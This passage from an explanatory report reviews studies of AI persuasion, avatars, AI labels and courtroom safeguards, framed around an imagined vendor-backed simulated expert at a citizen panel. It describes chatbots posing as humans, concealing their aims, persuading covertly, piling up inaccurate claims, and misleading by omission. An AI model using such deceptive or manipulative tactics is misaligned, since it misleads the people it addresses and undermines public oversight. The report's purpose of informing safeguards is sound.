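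| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues themselves. Afterwards, 43 came back for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

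In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds. This version was 4 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

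The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation, or its claim density, from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7 points. They also found the slower AI more human, but this did not make it more persuasive.

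This suggests that information matters more than rapport, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Listeners liked the slower AI less and had a minute and a half between replies to think of objections. Convinced listeners may also rate everything about a speaker more highly. In the fundraising experiment, listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on argument, empathy and enjoyment.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could not detect any remaining advantage for AI over humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so long replies without facts would probably not have worked as well.

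Listeners seemed largely unable to spot false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling of having learned a lot.

### What random instructions can prove

The researchers did not assign the number of claims in those conversations, so something else about the persuaders could explain the pattern. An earlier and larger project, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), provides stronger evidence. In it, 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models. Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, ask about the listener's views first, or provide plenty of facts and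 evidence.

Instructing the AI to provide facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to moral values or to ask for the listener's views first both did worse than the simple instruction. In general, instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

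Choosing the instructions at random matters because listeners affect how many claims they hear. A curious person asks more questions, gets more facts in reply, and may also be more willing to change her mind. If researchers only compared conversations with many claims to those with few, they could mistake the effect of her curiosity for the effect of the claims. Random assignment spreads curious people about evenly across the instructions, so any difference in persuasion beyond chance must come from the instructions.

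But an instruction to provide facts may also make replies longer, more specific or more relevant. We can credit the number of claims alone only if we assume that the instructions changed people's minds in no other way. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the general point that random assignment reveals the effect of being put in a condition, but that learning the effect of what people then say to each other requires further assumptions. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also uncertain because there were only eight instructions to compare. The estimate was 0.76, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.05 to 0.99.

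The result does not hold for every model either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four other models and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction. With GPT-4.1, the same instruction reduced the shift in opinion from 17 percentage points to 13.

### Facts without rapport, and rapport without facts

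The most direct comparison of content and manner comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. These are four of the versions:

| Version of the AI | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
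|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The version told to inform did far less to build rapport than the standard version but was not noticeably less persuasive. The version without evidence built as much rapport as the standard one but lost most of its persuasive effect, so a friendly manner was clearly not enough by itself.

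The short version used half as many words as the standard version and made about 18 claims instead of 26, yet it persuaded people at least as well. This is evidence against the idea that more claims are always better. A few facts that answer a person's own reasons may account for most of the effect. However, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard version's effect. Slowing the AI down in the debating experiment reduced its effect by about 30 percent, and this experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size. So rapport and extra claims may each still help a little.

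### The cost in accuracy

The instruction to provide facts also made some models less accurate. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 78 percent of claims as accurate under the other instructions but 62 percent under the instruction to provide facts. GPT-4o also made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction, up from fewer than 10, so a listener would have heard about nine false claims instead of about two.

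The false claims seem to have been a byproduct of making so many claims, not the cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The models tested are now old, and accuracy depends heavily on which model an operator picks. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so.

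### More claims than a panel can check

A panel that watches only for charm would see no problem with a plain, polite Dr. Moss who makes six factual claims in every answer. Motivation may not protect the panel's members, because the people in Chaiken's experiment who expected a discussion were the ones swayed by more arguments.

Suppose members question Dr. Moss by text about Cora, the 911 tool, and want to check every claim in the answers. The table uses claim counts from the debating experiments and an invented figure of five minutes to check each claim. The count for the debaters, about three claims in five replies, is estimated from the 1.6 claims that coaching added to each conversation, a 54 percent increase.

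| Who is answering | Words per reply | Claims per reply | Time to check one reply | Time to check six replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 5.7 | 28 minutes | 2 hours 51 minutes |
| AI slowed to human speed | 55 | 1.9 | 9 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Debater before coaching | 54 | 0.6 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

The AI's long reply has about five times as many words as the debater's but takes about nine times as long to check. At 240 words a minute, a member could read it in 75 seconds, and Dr. Moss would have another ready immediately. Different assumptions about checking time would change the totals but not these ratios. A limit on length would help, though even the slowed AI made about three times as many claims per reply as the debater.

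A panel can check claims faster than a lone listener because its members can divide the work. Ten people could check all 34 claims from the unrestricted AI in about 17 minutes if they had a transcript and knew where to look. Many of the claims would be too minor to need checking.

But Dr. Moss could also mislead the panel with true statements, which checking would not catch. It might make 34 accurate claims about calls that Cora handled well and never mention that the audit left out night calls. Someone would have to notice the omission, which is hard in a subject they have just begun to learn.

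### When is a changed mind a better-informed one?

The panel holds the hearing to learn from witnesses, so it is not distortion if members change their minds because Dr. Moss gave them new facts. The change is worth having if the facts are true, relevant and reasonably complete, and members understand them.

The number of claims can still cause distortion if members treat it as a sign of a strong case. A vendor's test of 60 calls could be described in one sentence or ten, with a separate claim for the date, the software version and each type of call. If the ten sentences swayed members more without telling them anything more about Cora's reliability, the extra effect would be distortion. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell how much of the AI's effect worked this way. Each claim may have added a little, or a longer list may have been more likely to include an argument the listener found convincing.

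Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging an AI's influence against a process that people already consider fair. They chose the deliberative poll. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about an issue may still agree that this is a good way to form an opinion on it.

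The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and had 4,088 people chat with one of six models, either about some of the proposals or about travel. About half of the proposals concerned rules for AI chatbots, which makes them unusually close to what a panel on AI might consider. The chats about the proposals tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The chats about travel showed no such pattern.

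The deliberative polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the chats left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

Their participants rated some models as much more enjoyable and compelling than others, and GPT-5 scored poorly on most of these measures. Yet the six models did not differ clearly in how they changed people's views.

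Matching a deliberative poll is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people learned anything, because a model could push opinion in the same direction with weak arguments. Poll organizers can also choose poor briefing materials, and a model that supplied a good argument they had missed would then look worse in the comparison. The models in this experiment were told to discuss the proposals, not to persuade people, so the result offers little reassurance about a persona told by a vendor to defend its product.

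### Hidden persuasion is weaker, but a hearing is not hidden

An operator might instead have an AI slip its arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this for eight weeks with 3,160 people who used a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

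The researchers treated one survey question as if it were a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The one open conversation moved the result by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1, which could have been chance. A finer scale did show a small effect from the hidden persuasion.

The hidden version failed partly because people rarely encountered it. Four in ten never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the subject came up, the chatbot wrote about a quarter as many words on it as in the open conversation. Yet people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up were no more persuaded, so a passing remark may be a weak argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

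Simulated expert testimony at a hearing is much closer to the open conversation, because the subject is fixed, the members have agreed to listen, and the expert can speak at length. But the expert's purpose may still be hidden. Members can see that Dr. Moss is talking about Cora without knowing that Dr. Moss's instructions favor the vendor.

A chatbot can be much less persuasive when people know its instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot. It moved opinion by about 13 points whether or not a label identified it as AI. When people also saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim, they were more suspicious of it, but it still moved their opinion by 6.3 points.

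### From a private chat to a hearing

Almost all of this research concerns attitudes on political issues, where people often already have a view and no answer is simply correct. A panel reviewing Cora also has to settle questions of fact, such as whether an audit was large enough. Members may be more careful with those questions, or they may rely more on the expert because they know less about them.

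The experiments also used typed conversations, which put human experts at a disadvantage. A debater who took 95 seconds to write 54 words wrote about 34 a minute. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a county engineer answering aloud could say about 240 words in the same time. If Dr. Moss also had to speak at a normal pace, much of its advantage in word count would disappear, but it would keep that advantage if members questioned it through a chat window.

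The AI's effect on listeners also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, but this fading helps a panel only if it votes long after the hearing.

Most importantly, these listeners were alone and heard only one side. On a panel, a member who catches a false claim can tell the others, and an opposing expert can point out what Dr. Moss omitted. A human opponent who must reply in writing may not have time to answer every claim. If the organizers give each side a simulated expert, the two may balance each other, but members will have twice as many claims to check.

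## Does a face, a voice or a human label add to an AI's influence?

Talking avatars changed people's choices more than a text chatbot did in a recent experiment, but we can't tell whether the face, the voice or the spoken exchange was responsible. Telling listeners that a message comes from an AI has usually done little to make it less persuasive, even though many people distrust AI enough to avoid a discussion it helps run.

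### Talking avatars against a text chatbot

In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 481 Americans talked with an AI about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes, and another 95 had no conversation. Most of the 481 talked with one of four avatars, each with a voice and a picture: a beluga whale, imitations of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The rest exchanged typed messages with an unnamed chatbot.

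Before and after, everyone chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories, such as soap and snacks. One product in each pair had less packaging, and each person's score was the number of times they picked the one with less.

| Version | Rise in score (out of 4) | Lead over no conversation, adjusted for starting score and background | Credibility rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
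| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 | 5.32 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 | 4.74 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 | 5.00 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 | 4.69 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | 4.69 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – |

People made an average of 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging choices, out of four, with each avatar than with the text chatbot. The avatars did not differ detectably from one another, so the effect did not require a famous face.

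The most useful comparison for a panel is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had the same neutral identity, similar instructions and the same facts. The woman led by 0.40 choices, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.67. Yet people found the two equally credible and rated their expertise almost the same (4.45 and 4.49). If Dr. Moss, the invented simulated expert, gained influence in this way, asking panel members how credible Dr. Moss seemed would not reveal that influence.

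Attitudes changed much less than choices. Only the whale reliably raised people's environmental attitudes above those of the group with no conversation, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. People who talked to either of the two celebrities scored higher than those who used the text chatbot, but by less than 0.3 points, and those who talked to the unnamed woman did not score reliably higher. No avatar detectably changed support for climate policies, the outcome closest to a panel's recommendation.

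About half of the participants returned two months later. Only those who had talked with the whale avatar still chose reliably more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. But some participants had talked with their avatar again in between, and direct comparisons did not establish that the whale worked better than the others.

### Why the face can't take the credit

Unlike the text chatbot, the unnamed woman had a picture and a synthetic voice, and participants spoke to her instead of typing. Any of these three differences could have produced the result. A picture might make the AI feel more like a person, and a voice might hold attention better than text. People who say aloud that they should buy refills may also feel more committed to doing so.

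Speaking could have changed the content too. People talk faster than they type, so five minutes of speech may convey more information. The AI also composed its replies live, so its wording differed between the two groups. If the spoken conversations did contain more information, part of the avatar's advantage would not be distortion.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same script, either as text, as a voice alone, or as a voice with a face. Even then, we would learn little about an avatar that nods and smiles if the face were a still picture like the one in this study.

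Earlier results are less favorable to avatars. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe an experiment in which people talked with a simulation of their future selves, and the text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects. In another, a visible character strengthened people's sense that someone was present but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

Choices in the shopping task were also easy to influence. Nobody paid for or received a product, the conversation had just been about packaging, and even people who had no conversation chose more low-packaging products the second time. A spoken conversation may have made the answer the researchers hoped for more obvious. A panel that spends three weekends on Cora, the 911 tool, has more reason to resist that kind of nudge.

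### Avatar witnesses to a burglary

In *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases*, Frumkin, Stone and colleagues (2025) compared videos of people with videos of avatars. Three women each played an eyewitness to an armed burglary, once with a standard American accent and once with a German, Mexican or Lebanese one. The researchers then made computer-animated avatars that looked like the women and used the same voice recordings. Each of 703 people, mostly students in London and their acquaintances, watched one two-minute video.

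Viewers rated the avatars higher than the humans, with averages of 5.98 and 5.58 on a 10-point scale that combined ratings such as credibility, accuracy and trustworthiness. They also thought the avatars were slightly less likely to be trying to deceive them (3.99 against 4.30).

A good part of that lead came from one woman's scores. When she spoke with a Lebanese accent, viewers gave her 5.29, the lowest score of any witness, but they gave the avatar with the same recording 6.28. With an American accent, she herself scored 6.12. Viewers seem to have held the Lebanese accent against the woman but not against the avatar. An engineer with a foreign accent might likewise be less credible than an avatar reading her words, although viewers did not penalize the German or Mexican accents in the same way.

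The comparison between human and avatar witnesses has two weaknesses. People who saw an avatar were eight years younger on average than those who saw a human, a gap that random assignment would almost never produce in groups this large. Frumkin and colleagues argue that the age difference should have favored the human witnesses, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The avatar videos also showed more of the courtroom.

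The researchers finished collecting data in 2018, which makes the study old for this subject. The avatars looked plainly artificial, and no AI chose their words. Viewers may have judged the avatars generously because they were new, or may have found it more natural to judge a real person harshly. The witnesses described what they had seen, so viewers had no technical argument to assess.

### Trusting a speaker and believing a statement

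A larger, newer study found that viewers trusted avatars less. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, showed 2,000 Americans short videos of people describing someone they knew. Half the descriptions were true and half were lies. The researchers used Microsoft Teams, a video-meeting program, to make two altered versions of each video. One smoothed the speaker's skin and replaced the background, and the other replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. These avatars stood in for real people telling their own stories, so they were not simulated experts.

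Each viewer judged six videos. Some saw only one kind, while others saw a mixture. The table leaves out the retouched videos, which had smaller effects.

| Outcome | One kind: original | One kind: avatar | Mixture: original | Mixture: avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the speaker (0–100) | 51.0 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 41.9 |
| Statements judged true | 59.9% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 57.7% |
| Judgments that were correct | 52.3% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |

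In the mixture, trust in avatars fell by 8 points, but viewers believed them about as often as they believed the people on video. Viewers were also no better or worse at telling truth from lies. The study could have missed a change of 1 or 2 percentage points, but a large one is unlikely.

Trust here is an opinion of the person, separate from whether one believes what the person has said. One participant wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars." Someone who feels that way may still find the story plausible and have no particular reason to think it is false.

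The avatars also changed what viewers paid attention to. When asked what had influenced their last judgment, 42 percent of those who saw an original video mentioned gaze or eye contact, compared with 17 percent of those who saw an avatar. Mentions of fluent speech rose from 33 to 52 percent, and mentions of a consistent story from 16 to 29 percent. Losing eye contact as a cue does a panel little harm, since people read it poorly. Paying more attention to consistency could even help, but relying more on fluency is risky with a language model.

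The two avatar studies disagree about whether avatars help or hurt a speaker's reputation, perhaps because their settings differed. Frumkin and colleagues showed each viewer a single witness, so viewers had nobody to compare the avatar with. When Navajas Fernández and colleagues showed people only avatars, trust fell by just 2.5 points. It fell further when viewers also saw real faces, perhaps because they wondered why some speakers were hiding theirs. A panel that hears Dr. Moss between two human engineers is more like this second group of viewers. Its members might trust Dr. Moss less than they trust the engineers and still accept what it tells them about Cora.

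### An AI label on the same message

If people dislike an avatar for being artificial but don't doubt what it says, telling them that an AI wrote a message may not make much difference either. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had a model write a message in favor of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They corrected any factual errors and gave each of 1,601 Americans one message to read. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

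The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the label made no reliable difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label, but the data are consistent with anything from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label might therefore remove nearly a third of the effect, or none of it. Labels did not detectably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

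People had noticed the labels, and 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, compared with 89 percent for the human label. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human label, which could matter for a panel chosen to reflect the public.

Gallegos and colleagues deliberately picked policies on which, as with Cora, few people had firm views. But their participants read one short message in July 2024 and could not question its author, so the experiment provides little evidence about a hearing where members get to know the speaker.

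### When people think they are talking to a human

Two experiments tested whether a chat partner's stated or apparent identity changes its influence, and their results conflict. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people chatted with a model that argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert." Separately, the researchers varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human style.

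Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the introduction nor the style made a detectable difference.

Not everyone in that group took "expert" to mean a human. In comments at the end, 45 percent clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result held when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI. Even so, the study tests the effect of the title "expert" better than it tests the effect of a convincing human identity.

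Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, made the human identity much more convincing. They recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The chatbot introduced as a human posed as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. It had a backstory, replied after a delay and made occasional spelling mistakes, and the study ran only during office hours. The researchers expected people to be more open with an AI because they would not fear losing face.

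People's confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. The same model wrote the replies in both cases, under the same instructions. People who believed they were talking to a human found their partner more neutral and less pushy, and the difference in perceived neutrality was statistically linked to the difference in persuasion.

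The true gap may be smaller. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people, about a third of the human group, who doubted that their partner was human. The researchers had no reason to remove similar people from the AI group, so those left in the human group may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, by 7 points, adding them back would lower the human group's average from about 13 points to 11, and the gap from 6 points to 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

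Ballot and colleagues offer two possible reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and the public may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier study. If the second explanation is right, labels could be more effective now than in 2024. The stronger deception may also explain part of the difference.

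None of the invented humans was an expert in medicine, so whatever people gained from believing they had a human partner probably didn't come from respect for credentials. An operator who passed Dr. Moss off as a real person might therefore gain influence even without inventing an impressive career for it.

### A role without a face

Sometimes an AI writes in character without this being disclosed. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to write political messages in the language of a Democrat or a Republican without naming a party. They showed these to 4,955 Americans, along with messages that GPT-4 had written without a role and messages by professional political consultants. The messages were about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged.

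Giving the AI a role that matched the reader's party did not make it reliably more persuasive overall than giving it no role or a role from the opposing party. Matching did help by about 4 points over an opposing role in two of the six cases, the messages arguing that elections are rigged and those against vaccine mandates. Even without a role, GPT-4 was 2 to 3 points more persuasive than the consultants.

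The role-play may not have been very good. Readers identified the intended party only 46 percent of the time, so many of them could not have felt that the writer was one of their own. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might play the part better. The messages had no name, face or life story, unlike the stakeholder personas that students met in the *Empty Chair* experiment. The result suggests that telling an AI to play a role does not by itself make it more persuasive, but we can't tell from it what happens when the audience can see and question the character.

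### People who would rather not take part

Everyone in all these experiments had agreed to take part, but citizens invited to a panel can decline. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans about online discussions in which either an AI or human moderators would do one of 12 tasks, such as summarizing contributions, checking facts or role-playing other points of view. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three assigned to an AI and three to humans.

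People were willing to take part in 47 percent of the discussions with humans and 40 percent of those with an AI. They expected a good discussion in 57 percent of the human cases and 48 percent of the AI ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this gap the "AI penalty." Among those who had firmly turned down at least one AI discussion, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans.

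The respondents only read descriptions, and some might have changed their minds after trying the tools. But people who receive an invitation in the mail also have to decide from a description alone.

The penalty was largest among people who saw AI as risky and smallest among those who saw benefits in it. This is a serious problem for a panel that oversees AI. Suppose organizers invite 100 residents, half of them wary of AI. With human witnesses, 24 from each half accept. With a simulated expert on the program, 24 of the comfortable residents still accept but only 16 of the wary ones do, so the wary share of the panel falls from 50 to 40 percent before anyone hears evidence. These figures are invented, but the overall drop in acceptance is close to the one in Germany. Balancing the panel by age and education might not correct this imbalance, because the divide depends mainly on people's views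 of AI.

### Distrusting AI and believing it anyway

Some of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in who took part. People who avoid AI are less likely to sign up for a chatbot study, and Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had used chatbots before. The persuasion experiments may therefore underestimate how much of the public would dismiss what an AI tells them.

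The questions also differ. People surveyed about joining an AI-run discussion report what they expect from AI in general. Someone who reads an argument for paying student-athletes can find its specific reasons convincing without trusting its author.

This works best when listeners can judge the reasons for themselves. The messages in these experiments relied on facts and evidence, which may be why the label mattered so little. If Dr. Moss tells a panel that an audit was sound without showing anyone the data, members have only its word to go on. Distrust of AI could then matter more, just as the expert's credentials mattered more when jurors in the industrial-chemicals trial heard jargon.

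### What a label can and can't do

Panel members should know when a speaker is an AI, whether or not the law requires organizers to tell them. Ballot and colleagues' result adds a practical reason, since a false human identity may make the same arguments more persuasive. But a label that only identifies the speaker as an AI is a weak defense against those arguments. Organizers also need to disclose the AI in the invitation, even though this may discourage some people, so that anyone who objects can find out before giving up a weekend.

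Disclosing an AI's aim appears to have more effect, as it did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people their chatbot's instructions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings about bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits make a country poorer, and ChatGPT tried to correct it.

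Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 when people had first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party. A stronger warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the fall to 0.86, or 28 percent less than without a warning. Both warnings limited the fall more than a general statement that AI models can be biased and that their makers try to correct this. People who saw the strongest warning did not simply stop paying attention, as they wrote more and argued back more.

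The equivalent for a panel would be to tell members that the vendor paid for Dr. Moss and chose its documents. This might prompt them to ask harder questions, though a vendor's commercial interest may provoke people less than a rival political party does.

Such a warning can also make people resist accurate claims. ChatGPT's arguments supported the view that most economists hold, so the people who resisted them kept more of their mistaken beliefs. Members who hear that the vendor is behind Dr. Moss may likewise discount a large independent audit of Cora that Dr. Moss presents. It would be more useful to tell them who produced each piece of evidence, because they could then be suspicious of the vendor's own test of 60 calls without dismissing the audit.

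## Which courtroom safeguards against persuasive presentation work?

Questions that expose a specific flaw can help jurors tell strong expert evidence from weak. Opposing experts and general warnings are more likely to make jurors doubt every expert. No standard safeguard directly addresses an expert's charm, and some American instructions tell jurors to take a witness's manner into account.

Researchers test whether a safeguard makes jurors more sensitive, so that they give less weight only to weak evidence, or merely more skeptical, so that they give less weight to strong evidence too. Suppose jurors give a strong audit a weight of 75 out of 100 and a weak one 55. A safeguard that lowers only the weak audit's weight, to 35, has improved their judgment, but one that also lowers the strong audit's weight, to 55, has not. An experiment that tested only the weak audit could not tell these safeguards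 apart, because that audit's weight would fall to 35 in both cases.

### Keeping weak testimony out

Before an expert testifies in an American federal court, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Much of this comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone can test the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, and whether the field accepts it. The law firm BLB&G (2026) suggests that lawyers who want to use AI evidence start from the same factors.

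An admission test can protect jurors who know no science by keeping bad testimony from them, but only if the judge can recognize bad science. Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges, most of whom supported the judge's role in screening testimony. Only about one in 20 clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and about as few understood error rates. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony about a study. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor peer review detectably affected their decisions. Judges may have improved since then, but these results cast doubt on how well the test protects jurors.

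Admitting weak testimony can also make it more convincing. In *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2009), Schweitzer and Saks found that people found expert testimony more persuasive when it was presented as trial evidence than in other settings. They seemed to assume that the judge had checked it, which fits Parrott and colleagues' suspicion that jurors trust anyone a court accepts as an expert.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs whether expert testimony is admitted, not how the expert delivers it. An admitted expert can still use charm to persuade jurors, who may learn little about why the testimony was admitted.

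### Excluding what would unfairly sway a jury

Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is "substantially outweighed" by a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury. The word "substantially" favors letting evidence in.

In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) gave mock jurors a murder case with or without photographs. About 38 percent of those who saw photographs voted to convict, compared with 9 percent of those who saw none. Neutral photographs also raised the conviction rate, so a judge who excluded only the gruesome ones would have left part of the effect in place.

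Judges also use Rule 403 to exclude material that would make jurors doubt all the evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites a criminal case in which the defense wanted to demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. The court refused to allow the demonstration because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. Jurors who watched it might have distrusted even real screenshots.

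A judge can't exclude a human expert's manner, because it comes with the testimony. With an AI avatar, a court could admit the words and exclude the face and voice. Rule 403 seems to let judges do this when the avatar adds emotion but no information.

A 2025 Arizona sentencing shows why a court might want safeguards against persuasive presentation. The family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident, played a video in which an AI version of him forgave the man who shot him. The judge said he loved it and imposed ten and a half years, one year more than prosecutors had requested. We can't tell whether the video affected the sentence, and courts apply evidence rules loosely at sentencing. An Arizona court later overturned a sentence in a case involving an AI-generated video of the victim, according to a headline linked from International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns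 Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### Questions from the other side

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court accepted that some weak evidence would pass admission tests. It described cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions as the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence."

Jurors need help evaluating expert evidence because they miss many flaws on their own. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) had 248 people eligible for jury service read a case in which an expert described a study. Each person read about either a sound study or one with a single flaw: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or a design that let the experimenter's expectations influence the outcome. Readers rated the evidence lower than in the sound version only when the control group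 was missing, and even that flaw did not change their verdicts.

Cross-examination can point jurors to flaws in scientific evidence, as *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (Austin and Kovera, 2015) found for missing control groups. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) found a similar effect in a mock trial with two opposing experts, one of whom had much better science. All the jurors heard lawyers question the experts about superficial matters such as credentials. Half also heard questions about flaws in the research, and these jurors were more likely to side with the expert who had the better evidence, which shows greater sensitivity to its quality.

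The benefit depends on the questioner understanding the methods. The lawyer must know that a control group matters and ask about it in words jurors can follow. For a panel reviewing Cora, the 911 tool, asking "Did the audit include night calls?" would probably help more than an hour of questions about the engineer's career.

Cross-examination can also mislead. In *Dirty Tricks of Cross-Examination* (Kassin, Williams and Saunders, 1990), a lawyer asked an expert a question that implied, without evidence, something damaging about the expert's reputation. Mock jurors then found the expert less credible, even if he denied the suggestion or the judge sustained an objection to the question. A hostile questioner could do the same to a county engineer at a panel hearing, but not to Dr. Moss, the invented simulated expert, who has no past to attack.

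Furman's report states that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is true of a facial recognition program that returns a name and a score. A language model can answer questions, but it is not under oath and has no career to lose, and its explanation of an earlier answer may not describe how it produced that answer. A human who relies on AI is easier to question. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert hurt his own side by using ChatGPT to help write his report.

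### More experts

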